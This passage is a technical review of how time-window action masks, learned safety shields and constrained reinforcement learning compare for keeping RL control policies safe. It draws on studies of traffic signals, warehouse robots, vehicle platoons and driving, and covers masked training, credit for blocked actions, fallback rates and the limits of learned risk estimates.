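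The worst outcome in the four studies was gridlock at the single signal in Bullhead City, which the timing rules caused. The same policy had an average travel time of 127 seconds when it could change phases freely. Designers therefore have to test the policy and the rules together, including what happens when the code blocks the same request many times in a row.

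## Should the policy be trained with the window or have it added afterwards?

Engineers can add a window to a finished policy or enforce it during training. Adding it afterwards requires no retraining, but blocked requests lead to situations that were absent from the policy's training, as happened with the traffic policies trained without timing rules. A policy trained with the window can plan around it, but learns nothing about what its actions would do outside the window.

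### Plans that a late window spoils

A small change to the purge example shows why planning matters. Suppose that a purge at hour 2 of an early day earns 35 points but needs preparation at hour 1, which subtracts 5, so the total is still 30. A policy trained without the window prepares at hour 1. If the code then blocks the purge, the preparation is wasted, and a purge in hours 4 to 6 brings the day's total to only 5. A policy trained with the window skips the preparation and earns 10.

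Ordinary Q-learning leads to the first policy because it values each action as if the best next action will always be available. Kalweit, Huegle and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Constrained Q-learning*, restrict the maximum in its update to the permitted actions. With the time written out, the update is

$$Q(s,t,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,t,a) + \alpha\Big[r + \gamma \max_{a' \in A(s',t')} Q(s',t',a')\Big],$$

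where $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $s'$ and $t'$ are the next state and time. In the example (with $\gamma = 1$), the restriction lowers the value of preparing from 30 to 5, which is less than the 10 points for not preparing.

Filtering actions only after training leaves the learned values unchanged. Kalweit and colleagues prove with a counterexample that the filtered policy need not be the best permitted one. In their example, one route leads either to 3 points through a forbidden state or to 1 point through permitted states, and another route leads to 2 points. The policy filtered after training takes the first route because of the 3 points but gets only 1, since the filter blocks the forbidden state, while the policy trained with the restriction gets 2.

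The same researchers trained a simulated car to change lanes on a motorway. It had to leave safe gaps, keep right where possible, and change lanes at most twice in ten seconds. The car stayed in its first lane in all ten training runs when the rules were added only after training. When the training update included the rules, it drove close to its desired speed and broke none of them.

### How masked training works

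Policy gradient methods, such as the PPO algorithm in the pit-stop study, adjust the probabilities of actions directly. The network gives each action a score $z_a$, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities. Once the mask has replaced the forbidden scores with a large negative number, such as minus 100 million, the probabilities of the permitted actions add up to 1:

$$\pi(a \mid s,t) = \frac{\exp(z_a)}{\sum_{b \in A(s,t)} \exp(z_b)} \quad \text{for } a \in A(s,t).$$

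After a run, the learner raises the chosen action's score in proportion to $1-\pi(a \mid s,t)$ times the return, and lowers every other action's score in proportion to that action's probability times the return. Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, give an example with four actions that start with equal scores. The mask forbids action 3, and the policy chooses action 1 and earns 1 point.

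| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 | Action 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, no mask | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Direction of change, no mask | +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Probability, mask | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Direction of change, mask | +0.67 | −0.33 | 0 | −0.33 |

Huang and Ontañón prove that the gradient computed with the mask is correct for the masked policy, because the mask either leaves each action's score unchanged or replaces it with a constant, and both operations are differentiable.

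The training code must also use the masked probabilities. If engineers put a mask between the policy and the plant but leave the training code unchanged, it computes the gradient from a different distribution than the one that produced the actions. In a simple strategy game, this mistake did little harm on small maps, but on the largest map the learner needed 49% of the training time to master the task, compared with 18% with correct masking. *Gym-μRTS* (2021) found that the mistake was a clear disadvantage in the full version of the game.

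Huang and Ontañón also tried subtracting points for forbidden actions instead of masking them. On all but the smallest map, the penalized learners averaged at most 1 point, while the masked learners averaged 40. The game had up to several hundred forbidden actions at each step. A time window often removes just one, so masking should help less with a window. At traffic signals with only minimum and maximum green times, masking barely changed travel times.

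### Why the policy needs a clock

A mask shows whether an action is possible now but not how long it will remain possible. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the problem with a two-state task that lasts a fixed number of steps. In the first state, the policy can stay and earn nothing, or earn 1 point by jumping to the second state. It cannot leave the second state and loses 1 point at every step there.

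The best plan is to jump on the last step, but a policy that cannot see the time can't tell which step is last, because every step in the first state looks the same. The best it can do is never jump. Similarly, a policy waiting for a good moment inside a window needs to know when its last chance is coming.

Learning also suffers when the time is not an input, because the learner gets different results in what appears to be the same state and averages them. Pardo and colleagues added the remaining time to the inputs of PPO on 19 simulated control tasks, and performance improved on many of them. Without that input, training often failed badly when later rewards counted as much as early ones.

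If the window never moves, the time since the start is the only timing input the policy needs. If the window can move, the inputs should include the time left until it opens and closes. For a minimum dwell time, they should include the time since the last switch. When the policy has the clock as an input, a fixed window does not in principle make the task harder to learn. *Confessions of a Masked MDP* (Reboul, Croissant and Halconruy, 2026) points out that learning with a known mask is statistically the same as ordinary reinforcement learning.

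### Which action gets the credit

If the code blocks requests during training, each record contains two actions, the one the policy proposed and the one the plant executed. Suppose the policy requests a purge at hour 2 of an ordinary day, the code blocks it, and a later purge at hour 5 earns 10. A learner that credits the proposed action will record that purging at hour 2 earned 10, when it would actually have earned −40. The mistake is harmless while the window is in force, but if engineers later open hour 2, the policy will rate a purge at that hour as highly as waiting.

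The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends training the critic, the network that estimates values, on the executed action. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026) trains the policy on the executed action, because a learner can overvalue unsafe actions it proposes when the filter corrects their consequences.

Crediting the proposed action can also slow learning. *I'm Sorry Dave, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Seurin, Preux and Pietquin, 2019) studies systems that reject a forbidden action and leave the state unchanged. Q-learning then gives the rejected action $\gamma$ times the value of the best action in that state. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the two values differ by only 1%, so the learner is slow to stop requesting the rejected action. In a maze with many forbidden actions, standard Q-learning found the exit only about 20% of the time. Adding a training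 term that kept the values of forbidden actions below those of permitted ones reduced forbidden requests and raised the success rate.

Under a time window, a blocked request to change the lights has the same effect as a request to keep them, so the two requests can have exactly equal values. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this action aliasing in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*. A common remedy is a small penalty for each correction.

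The advice to credit the executed action does not always hold. In tests by Krasowski and colleagues, storing that action helped when the code moved a request to the nearest safe action, but impaired training when the code replaced the request with a different action. They recommend it only for methods that can learn from actions another controller chose, such as Q-learning. PPO has to use the probability of the action the policy drew. *FAITH* (2026) therefore combines the probability of the proposed action with the return from the actual run, which treats the blocking code as part of the plant. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues prove in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) that this approach can still reach the best safe policy, provided that the filter blocks only unsafe actions, never changes, and stays in place after training. The same argument applies to a fixed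 window if the state includes the clock.

A mask avoids the whole problem, since the policy can only propose actions that the plant will execute.

### Late constraints on a warehouse robot

*Progress Constraints for Reinforcement Learning in Behavior Trees* (Rietz, Kartašev and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct comparison of the two choices. A simulated robot has to pick up an item and deliver it without hitting a forklift. A behaviour tree, a hand-written set of rules for switching between controllers, selects one of three learned controllers for moving, grasping and placing. The constraints mask actions that would undo a finished step, such as letting go of the item on the way. They depend on a learned estimate of the consequences rather than on time, but there is the same choice between training the policy with them and adding them afterwards.

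| Training | Constraints in the test | Success | Timeouts | Episodes with a dropped item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraints | no | 78% | 3% | 54.6% |
| No constraints | yes | 44% | 31% | 0.2% |
| Penalty for violations | no | 83% | 1% | 13.8% |
| Penalty for violations | yes | 82% | 1% | 1.1% |
| Constraints in force | yes | 93% | 0% | 0% |

Over 1,000 test episodes per row, constraints added after training almost eliminated dropped items but cut the first policy's success rate from 78% to 44%. Most of the additional failures were timeouts. Rietz and colleagues give the example of a controller that has learned to place an item by dropping it from too high. Once the mask blocks the drop, the controller has no other way to finish and runs out of time.

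The policy trained with a penalty dropped only from 83% to 82%, which is within the noise. It already avoided most of the forbidden actions, so the mask rarely changed its behaviour. How often a trained policy selects forbidden actions is therefore a useful warning sign, although the traffic results show that even frequent blocking can be harmless when a short wait solves the problem.

### Actions that are rarely permitted

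A policy can also train under a rule without a mask, in which case the code ignores or penalises forbidden requests. Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues show in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026) how this can make a policy unlearn an action before reaching a state where it is useful. In the game Craftax, a player can descend only at a staircase. Everywhere else the action is useless, so each update lowers its probability. Because the same network handles every state, the probability also falls at staircases that the player has not reached yet.

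They prove a bound for a simplified network with fixed features. If there are $n$ actions and the policy has not yet reached the state where action $a$ is valid, then after $T$ updates

$$\pi_T(a \mid s^*) \le \frac{e^{-K_T}}{n},$$

where $s^*$ is that state and $K_T$ adds up the downward pushes so far. The proof assumes that the invalid action is strictly worse than some valid one in the states already visited, and that the network represents $s^*$ similarly to those states. In Craftax, the probability of descending at a staircase started at about 2.3% and fell below 0.01% within 50 million frames. It stayed below 1% for more than 100 million. With a mask, it remained high throughout. The unmasked policy eventually recovered and scored 43.9, close to the masked policy's 45.6, so most of the loss was training time.

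The same problem could affect a purge that is possible in only two hours of a ten-hour shift, especially if training penalises requests at other hours. The effect should be weaker if the code drops these requests without a penalty, because a dropped request is no worse than waiting. A clear clock input should also help the network tell the hours apart.

Conversely, a policy trained with the mask may perform poorly without it. When Zabounidis and colleagues removed the mask from the finished Craftax policy, its score fell from 45.6 to −0.9. *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling* (2026) describes a likely contributing cause. Training lowers the policy's rating of permitted actions that turn out badly but does not correct its rating of forbidden ones, so a forbidden action may end up rated higher. Such a collapse is not inevitable, since Huang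 and Ontañón's agents kept between 43% and 84% of their score without the mask.

Zabounidis and colleagues restored most of the performance by also training the network to predict which actions are valid. A time window does not need this, because the code can read the clock. But a policy trained with a window depends on it afterwards. Engineers who want to widen the window should first retrain the policy or test it during the added hours.

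### Hand-made masks in operations research

The masks in the games exclude actions that are impossible or useless. A time window also forbids possible actions, based on a designer's judgement. Stappert, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research*, tested masks based on such judgement on three business problems.

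In one example, a company must keep its electricity use below a limit of 1.24 all day. It can switch off the air conditioning up to three times a day, for 15 minutes each time. The policy's inputs are the last period's use, a forecast for the next period and the number of switch-offs left. The mask allows a switch-off only if the forecast is above a threshold, so a higher threshold makes the mask stricter. The table gives the share of 100 test days on which the trained policy succeeded.

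| Forecast error (standard deviation) | No mask, or threshold up to 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 56% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.10 | 0% | 46% | 74% | 85% |
| 0.20 | 0% | 23% | 31% | 61% |
| 0.30 | 0% | 17% | 23% | 48% |
| 0.40 | 0% | 0% | 17% | 34% |

Without a mask, the policy failed every day, even with perfect forecasts. An untrained policy that switches off half the time uses up its three allowed switch-offs in about 90 minutes. The reward comes only at the end of the day, so the learner probably had almost no successes to learn from. A strict mask saves the three switch-offs for the peaks.

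The comparison may overstate the need for a mask, because the load curve was the same every day but the time of day was not one of the policy's inputs. If it had been, the policy might have learned when the peaks came. A fixed time window around the peaks might also have worked, without a forecast.

A strict mask sometimes hurt in the inventory problem, where a company decides how much stock to order. The masks kept orders close to, or at least as high as, those of a standard rule that works best when running out of stock is very expensive. When a lost sale cost four times as much as storing an item for one period, the masks lowered average costs by 2–5%. When the two costs were equal, the rule was too cautious, and the masks raised average costs by about 4% with fixed delivery times and 9–16% with random ones. Training could not fix this because the masks had removed the better orders.

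### Rewarding good timing without blocking bad timing

A designer could also let the policy act at any time and reward it only for acting at the right times. *Dynamical Priors as a Training Objective in Reinforcement Learning* (Subaharan, 2026) tests this in a task called Decision Window. A signal rises over 100 steps, and the policy earns a reward only if it acts within a certain period. After 800 training episodes, a standard policy gradient learner's probability of acting was low and almost flat. Subaharan's explanation is that the learner held back to avoid acting too early.

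This window limits the reward rather than when the policy may act, so the result does not show that a hard action window makes policies passive. With a hard window, an early request has no effect, so the learner has less reason to avoid acting altogether. A deadline would also stop it from waiting forever.

A second learner, trained with an extra term, became gradually more likely to act as the signal rose. But that term pulls the probability of acting towards a smoothed copy of the signal, so a rise would be expected even if the learner had not learned the window. The study measured only these probabilities and reports no task scores. It shows that training on well-timed rewards alone can produce a policy that hardly ever acts, which is a reason to check how often a policy acts as well as how often it acts at a bad time.

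### Adding a window to a finished policy

Engineers who have no simulator and can't risk live experiments may still be able to retrain the policy from old records, by running Q-learning on a log and restricting the maximum to permitted actions. Kalweit and colleagues did this with about 20,000 recorded steps of driving on German motorways, a quarter of them lane changes. In simulated traffic with 20 to 40 vehicles, the resulting policy performed as well as one that had learned from 500,000 simulated steps, though the gap was larger in dense traffic. The log has to contain enough permitted actions in the situations that the window will create.

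If a supplier delivers only the finished policy, engineers have to add the window afterwards. Stappert and colleagues suggest that a business can put a new mask on a trained policy, but all the masked policies they tested had trained with their masks, and the warehouse results show how badly adding one after training can go. Engineers can use the trial run alongside the existing controller both to help place the window and to see how often it would block the policy. They need a simulator or a supervised trial to see what the policy does after a block.

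Engineers should also check what the policy observes after a block. If its inputs include the last action, the code must supply the action that was executed, not the one that was blocked. Otherwise, the policy may treat a blocked purge as done and never select it again. If the policy scores every action, the code can take the best permitted one instead of the default, but this needs its own test, as the masked traffic policies showed.

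Finally, the code can limit how long the policy stays stuck. After a set number of consecutive blocked requests, it can hand control to a simple controller that engineers have already tested with the window. On the three-signal road network, even fixed 30-second phases did better than the learned PressLight policy under the unfamiliar timing rule. For a single action such as the purge, the code can instead force the action at a deadline, if doing so is safe.

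## How do learned safety shields compare with a fixed window?

A hard action window blocks a purge at hour 2 even when the plant's sensors clearly show that residue has built up early. A shield checks the current state, so it can permit an action at an hour that is usually dangerous, or block one at an hour that is usually safe. It needs an estimate of how dangerous each action is in each state. If that estimate is learned from data, the shield can't be relied on for states and actions the data doesn't cover.

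### Building a shield

Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, describe software that builds a shield in five steps.

1. The designer states a safety property, for example that a robot never enters a tile of lava.
2. The designer supplies a model of the system. This is a Markov decision process with only the features that matter for the property, such as the robot's position.
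3. For each state and action, the software computes the risk. This is the probability of breaking the property if the policy takes the action now and behaves as safely as possible afterwards.
4. The designer sets a threshold $\delta$, and the shield permits every action whose risk is at most $\delta$.
5. If the policy requests any other action, the shield replaces it, for example with the permitted action that has the lowest risk or the one that the policy rates highest.

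In symbols, the risk is

$$\text{risk}(s,a) = \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\, p_{min}(s'),$$

where $p_{min}(s')$ is the lowest probability of breaking the property that any policy can achieve from $s'$. The software computes these numbers once, before training. Afterwards the shield only has to look them up, and it can also work as an action mask.

Pranger and Könighofer tested such shields on small grids. In one, an agent had to reach a goal across slippery tiles beside lava, with a probability of 0.1 of slipping north or south. They trained agents with shields at thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001, and agents without a shield, averaging five runs of each. With either threshold, the agents earned high rewards early and rarely slipped into the lava. Agents without a shield also learned to earn reasonable rewards but kept slipping into the lava throughout training.

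Suppose, as a simplification, that each move has a 0.1 probability of sliding the agent one tile closer to the lava. An agent one tile away then has a 0.1 probability of entering the lava on its next move. From two tiles away, entering the lava takes two slides in a row, which has a probability of about 0.01, and from three tiles away the probability is about 0.001. The looser threshold therefore keeps the agent about two tiles away and the stricter one about three.

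In the second grid, an opponent could catch the agent. The shield assumed that the opponent would always make the worst possible move for the agent, and the shield's threshold was 0. Agents with the shield soon learned to reach the goal and avoid the opponent, while agents without it never learned to avoid the opponent reliably. In both grids, the software generated the model from the program that ran the test, so the model matched the test exactly. The results show what a shield can do with a perfect model, which few real systems have.

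### A shield that looks only at the clock

A fixed window is a shield whose risk estimate depends only on the time. If the designer gives the restricted action $b$ a risk of 0 inside the window and 1 outside it, and sets any threshold below 1, the shield permits exactly the actions in the window's set $A(s,t)$.

This also shows which errors a window makes. Suppose the designer knows the true risks and closes every hour $t$ at which

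$$\max_s\, \text{risk}(s,t,b) > \delta.$$

This window never permits $b$ when an exact shield with the same threshold would block it. But if $b$ is dangerous in even one state at some hour, the window blocks it in all states at that hour, so its errors are needless blocks. If the designer judges each hour by its average risk, the window blocks less but permits $b$ in rare dangerous states, such as when a vent is blocked at a normally safe hour. A shield with exact risks avoids both errors at each step. A learned shield can make both errors at any hour, and their timing is harder to predict.

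A fixed window requires much less knowledge than a shield. The designer has to know which hours are dangerous for one action and whether the default action is safe. A shield needs the transition probabilities for every state and action that matter for safety. It also needs sensors that report the state correctly, because a wrong reading makes it look up the risk for the wrong state.

### Shields with clocks

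Some safety rules depend on both elapsed time and the system's current state. *It's Time to Play Safe* (Bloem, Jensen and colleagues, 2020) builds shields for such rules from timed automata, which are diagrams of a system's modes with clocks attached. In its light switch example, the light must stay on for at least 1 and at most 5 time units, and while it is off, it must blink at least once every 3 time units.

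The software treats the rule as a game between the shield and a system that may do anything. It finds every combination of mode and clock reading from which the shield can keep the rule forever. The shield then blocks any action that would leave this set. If waiting any longer would leave the set, the shield acts itself. This action is forced, but its timing can depend on the state.

Another version gives the policy a list of safe actions before it chooses, and removes waiting from the list when time runs out. The policy can still choose among the remaining actions. The masks at traffic signals, by contrast, permitted the current phase until the timer forced a change.

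Bloem and colleagues tested a timed shield on a simulated platoon, in which a learned policy controls the cars behind a leader. Each car can brake, hold its speed or accelerate, with a top speed of 20 metres per second. The policy earns more when the cars stay close together, but loses reward if a gap shrinks to 5 metres. Each run lasted 2,000 time units or until a crash. The table covers 1,000 runs per platoon. (Its original caption gives 10,000, but the average running times fit only 1,000.)

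| Cars | Crashes, no shield | Reward, no shield | Reward, shield added after training | Reward, shield in training and test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 703 | 747 | 915 | 603 |
| 4 | 13 | 1,070 | 685 | 393 |
| 6 | 0 | 638 | 617 | 375 |
| 8 | 85 | 477 | 495 | 386 |
| 10 | 983 | 170 | 608 | 342 |

With the shield, no run ended in a crash. Without it, the policy for four cars crashed in only 13 runs, and adding the shield lowered that policy's average reward by 36%. The shield has to leave enough room in case the leader brakes from full speed to a standstill. The simulated leader picked one of three options at random every second. Ten braking choices in a row are enough to stop it from 20 metres per second, but they have a probability of only about 1 in 59,000. Without the shield, the policy learned to drive closer than the shield allows, and it rarely crashed. A time window would be of little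 use here, because the danger depends on gaps and speeds and can arise at any time.

In all five platoons, adding the shield after training gave higher rewards than training with it. This may be because the shield corrected actions after the policy had chosen them, which Pranger and Könighofer warn can bias what the policy learns. The warehouse robot, however, did best when it trained with its constraints. Bloem and colleagues call for more experiments.

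### A limit on total risk

A shield that must rule out every danger can do so without ever interfering with a safe policy, if its model is correct. Once some risk is acceptable, no shield can guarantee in every system that it will keep the risk within the limit and never interfere with a safe policy. Heck and colleagues prove this with a five-state example in which the acceptable probability of a disaster is at most 50%. The system moves at random to one of two states, and in each the policy can choose a safe action or a disastrous one.

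A policy that chooses the disastrous action in only one of the two states meets the limit, but a policy that chooses it in both causes a disaster every time. The shield observes only the state that the system reaches. Permitting the action in both states fails to stop the second policy, while blocking it in either state interferes with a policy that meets the limit.

Shields for probabilistic limits therefore have to be too lax or too strict for some policies, even with a perfect model. Heck and colleagues compared several such shields on policies that pursue reward and ignore safety. The strictest shield in the table blocks every action that adds any risk. The second compares the risk added at each step with a fixed allowance. The third considers the decisions in a log of past decisions one at a time, and permits each only if the worst policy the shield would then allow still meets the limit.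 This is the same kind of calculation as the floor $F$ for a window. Each cell gives the probability of disaster, then the share of actions the shield permitted.

| Task and limit | No shield | No added risk | Allowance per step | Built from a log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone delivery, 5% | 24.0% | 0% / 21% | 0.1% / 21% | 5.0% / 26% |
| Drone delivery, 20% | 24.0% | 0% / 21% | 24.0% / about 100% | 20.0% / 66% |
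| Battery management, 5% | 47.9% | 0% / 77% | 47.9% / about 100% | 5.0% / 85% |

The shield with an allowance per step either behaved almost like the strictest shield or permitted nearly every action. The shield built from a log always met the limit and used all of it. It usually needed about 40,000 additions to approach its final share of permitted actions. Another version learns while the system runs. It blocks each new risky decision the first time and permits it from the next episode if the limit still holds. Updating within an episode would be faster, but Heck and colleagues prove that it can permit unsafe policies.

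A shield can do better if the policy gives it more information. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026), the policy specifies in advance how it will divide the permitted risk among the possible next states. In the five-state example, it could assign all the risk to the first state and none to the second, and the shield would then permit the disastrous action only in the first. At every step, the shield checks that the average of the new risk budgets does not exceed the current budget, so small risks cannot add up to more than the limit.

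### Learning the model from data

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues developed this shield for systems with unknown transition probabilities. They compute an interval for each probability, and the shield assumes the worst values in the intervals. The simplest way to learn a model is to use the observed frequency of each outcome after each action. But if an action caused no crash in ten trials, that model gives a crash a probability of 0, and the shield permits the action.

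A shield needs even more data than a single hour of a window, because its confidence intervals must all be right at once, which makes each one wider. For 95% confidence in a model with 1,000 uncertain transitions, the crash probability could still be as high as 10% after 100 trials without a crash, and about 1% after 1,000.

The guarantee becomes statistical. With 95% confidence, the intervals contain all the true probabilities, and when they do, every policy that obeys the shield meets the limit. In up to 5% of possible data sets, the shield may be too lax.

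The tests covered two versions each of three simulated tasks, with between 10 and 20,000 samples for every state and action. Shields that used plain frequencies often failed to meet the safety limit with small and moderate samples, although their policies earned high rewards. Shields with intervals met the limit, but their policies earned less when data were scarce. As the samples grew, their results approached those of a shield with the true probabilities. In a slippery version of Pac-Man, the smallest samples left the intervals so wide that no shield could meet the limit. Each evaluation covered only 15 episodes and could easily have missed small breaches, so the proof is the main support for the intervals.

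The samples also came from a simulator that could try every action in every state. A real log contains many records of common situations but few or none of situations that arise only after something has gone wrong. No amount of data can prove that an outcome never happens, so the method also needs either a list of the possible outcomes or a minimum probability for each one.

Other systems train a neural network to predict the danger of an action directly. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (Zhong, Liu and Wang, 2026) shows why a threshold on such predictions can be unreliable. Adding a special training term reduced the average error in the network's predicted collision probabilities from 14 percentage points to 4, but barely improved its ranking of actions by danger. So a network can rank actions well and still predict probabilities that are too low, in which case a 5%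 threshold permits a much higher risk. Zhong and colleagues use the network only to choose among actions that a shield without learned parts has already approved.

### Shields that adapt during training

Collecting data before there is a shield may be dangerous. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) train the policy and the shield together. The software starts with a list of the possible outcomes but not their probabilities. After every 1,000 episodes, it estimates the probabilities from what the agent has done and builds a new shield. The shield aims to keep the risk over the next 100 steps at or below 5%.

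In 5% of steps, the agent takes a random action that the shield does not check. Otherwise, the shield could keep blocking a safe action indefinitely, just as a fixed window keeps an hour closed. Without these unchecked actions, the agent missed better routes in two of the five simulated tasks.

Each experiment was repeated 100 times. In most tasks, the adaptive shield led to about as many unsafe episodes during training as a shield with the true probabilities. How many steps it looked ahead made a large difference. In one task, the agent chose between a safe road and a more rewarding but dangerous one, each 100 steps long. With a look-ahead of 75 steps or fewer, the final policy took the dangerous road, and 40.1% of its episodes were unsafe. With 100 steps or more, no episodes were unsafe. In another task, where the agent had to avoid falling into a gravity well, extending the look-ahead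 from 6 to 200 steps cut unsafe episodes from 47.1% to 1.5%, but the average reward also fell, from 24.6 to 1.2.

A window's designer can make a similar mistake by judging each hour only on its immediate results when an action's harm comes much later.

### Shared blind spots

A second check is most useful if it fails in different situations from the first, but a shield trained on the policy's own data may fail in the same ones. If the policy has never encountered a danger, neither its learned values nor the shield's model will account for it, and the shield can let through mistakes it should block. A log from careful operators can mislead a shield just as it can mislead the designer of a window.

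In a task where an aircraft must avoid another plane, the adaptive shields kept the agent on its first, imperfect route even if a safer one existed, according to Brorholt and colleagues. The agent visited profitable states more often, so the risk intervals for those states narrowed and the states seemed safer than ones it had rarely tried. The final policies were unsafe in 8.3% of episodes, above the 5% threshold. The rate was 12.9% with a new shield every 250 episodes and 7.0% with one every 2,000, perhaps because the early shields had less data. The gravity task, by contrast, had more unsafe episodes when updates were rarer, so no interval suits every task.

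The best reply to this objection is that a shield can treat missing data as danger. If its uncertainty intervals are wide for rare situations, it blocks actions where the policy has little experience, so gaps in the data they share lead to needless blocks instead of accidents. Engineers can also collect data that do not depend on the policy, by sampling every action in a simulator or recording deliberate failures. Zhong and colleagues included failures in training, and the collision rate rose by 3 percentage points when they left them out.

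This reply works only for dangers that the model can represent. An interval captures uncertainty about the probability of a listed outcome, but not about an outcome missing from the list or a condition that no sensor records. A window can protect against such a danger if the danger happens to occur during the closed hours. The designer's errors in choosing the hours are also less likely to coincide with the policy's errors, unless both come from the same log.

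### When no action is safe

Sometimes every available action exceeds the shield's threshold. Pranger and Könighofer's software then permits only the lowest-risk action, or several if they tie. Brorholt and colleagues permit every action within one percentage point of the safest. The threshold no longer applies in such states, so the probability of an accident can be much higher than the designer intended.

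Before the first update, the cautious adaptive shields were in this fallback mode most of the time, because without data every action looked dangerous. In the aircraft task, they stayed in it for much of training. Anyone who knew only the 5% threshold would have overestimated the protection.

For robots, Zhong and colleagues define a fixed sequence of fallbacks. The robot first tries to stop. If that does not solve the problem, it backs up to the last position where it had a permitted action, then searches for new actions, and finally asks a person to take over. To keep stopping possible, the shield approves an action only if the robot could still brake safely afterwards. A fixed window instead falls back on a default action, which the code can always execute, but nothing checks whether that action is safe in the current state.

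An early road test shows why it matters how often the fallback is used. In *SafetyNet*, Vitelli, Chang and colleagues (2021) trained a driving policy on 300 hours of human driving and added a layer of hand-written rules that checked each planned path for collisions, traffic violations and movements the car could not make. If a path failed, the layer replaced it with the most similar path that passed. The table gives simulated events per 1,000 miles.

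| Event | Policy alone | With fallback layer | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 91.5 | 4.6 | −95% |
| Close calls | 74.5 | 45.0 | −40% |
| Uncomfortable braking | 312.8 | 24.2 | −92% |
| Passive driving | 213.9 | 277.0 | +29.5% |

Passive driving means the car was much slower than the human driver in the same scene and had fallen behind. The layer prevented about 87 collisions per 1,000 miles and added about 63 passive episodes. Some collisions remained because the rules did not limit how close the car came to the lane boundary and did not fully allow for errors in predicting other drivers.

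The team then drove more than 150 miles in San Francisco with human safety drivers on board. The fallback layer was in control for about 7.9% of the driving time. The test was too short to reveal much about the accident rate, since at the simulated rate of 4.6 collisions per 1,000 miles, about half of all 150-mile tests would have no collisions. Fallback is common enough to measure over that distance, and it shows how much of the safety depended on the rules instead of the learned policy.

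The fallback rate also helps distinguish a safe controller from one that mostly stands still, as Zhong and colleagues argue. They report both rates for a simulated robot arm, over 600 episodes per version.

| Version | Task completed | Collision | Stuck | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 54% | 18% | 12% | 0% |
| With a simple collision check | 53% | 11% | 14% | 6% |
| With the full shield | 55% | 4% | 17% | 11% |
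| Full shield, random choice of action | 31% | 7% | 22% | 12% |
| Full shield, learned ranking of actions | 62% | 3% | 9% | 8% |

Even when the robot chose at random from the available actions, the shield kept its collision rate at 7%, compared with 18% for the policy alone. But the robot completed only 31% of its tasks, so reporting only collisions would make this version look like an improvement. Adding the learned ranking to the full shield raised completed tasks from 55% to 62% and reduced fallback from 11% to 8%, so the robot was not safer merely because it stopped more often. For a fixed window, the corresponding figures are the share of requests that the code blocks and the number of forced actions.

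### Changing conditions

A shield can respond immediately to a change that shows up in the state, while a fixed window stays the same until someone moves it. For example, a shield that includes road friction in its model can require longer gaps as soon as the road becomes wet.

A learned shield's risk estimates become wrong without warning when a change affects something outside the model. Zhong and colleagues caution that a new building, different lighting or a modified robot can invalidate the network's probabilities. The guarantees of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues and the method of Brorholt and colleagues also assume that the transition probabilities stay fixed.

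Learning from new data may also be slow. Suppose an action caused no accidents in 1,000 trials, and then wear raises its true accident probability to 20%. After 100 more trials with 20 accidents, the combined estimate is 20 in 1,100, or 1.8%. The upper end of a 95% interval is below 3%, so a shield with a 5% threshold would still permit the action. Discarding old records speeds up the response but widens the intervals and leads to more needless blocks.

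### Audit and computing cost

An engineer can audit a window by reading a few lines of code and testing requests just before and after each edge. A shield with hand-written rules is harder to audit. *Shielded Controller Units for RL with Operational Constraints Applied to Remote Microgrids* (Nekoei, Blondin-Massé and colleagues, 2026) makes the task manageable by splitting the shield into small units. The system supplies a remote village from a wind turbine, a battery and two fuel generators. Each device has its own unit, and further units handle rules that concern several devices, so experts can check one set of rules at a time. In simulation, the learned controller satisfied every constraint and reduced fuel consumption by 24%. The guarantee that the constraints will hold requires an accurate software model of each device, and in the simulation these models always had the exact state.

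For a learned shield, the auditor also has to examine the data, the estimation method and the states the data do not cover, and repeat the work after each update. Putting a fixed window around the learned shield, so that an action must pass both, can limit this work. The code must also check the shield's replacement actions against the window. The learned shield can still block actions needlessly or miss dangers inside the window, but its errors cannot permit the restricted action outside the window.

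A fixed window needs almost no computation. Shields that look up risks in a stored table are also fast once the table is built. In tests by Heck and colleagues, simple shields handled about 2,000 to 3,000 requests per second, and shields that learned during operation handled 700 to 1,800, with simulation time included. Building the table is harder because Pranger and Könighofer's software must list every state, so it works only for small models.

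Neural networks are slower to run than hand-written rules. On the robot's own computer, Zhong and colleagues measured 14 milliseconds for the hand-written shield and a median of 590 milliseconds for a full decision with the learned predictions. Either would be fast enough for a traffic signal with one decision every four seconds. A car at 20 metres per second travels almost 12 metres in 590 milliseconds, so the network is too slow for its emergency checks.

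## How does constrained reinforcement learning compare with a fixed window?

Constrained reinforcement learning builds the safety limit into training and adds no check while the system runs. The designer chooses what to limit, such as the number of badly timed purges. The trained policy can then act at any hour if the benefit justifies the risk, which a fixed window does not allow. But the limit usually applies to an average over many runs, whereas a window holds in every run, including on the first day of training.

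### A price on cost

The underlying model is the constrained Markov decision process. It adds to the ordinary model a cost $c(s,a)$ for each action and a limit $d$. Let $V_r^{\pi}$ and $V_c^{\pi}$ be the expected discounted sums of reward and cost when policy $\pi$ runs from the start. The problem is then

$$\max_{\pi} V_r^{\pi} \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_c^{\pi} \le d.$$

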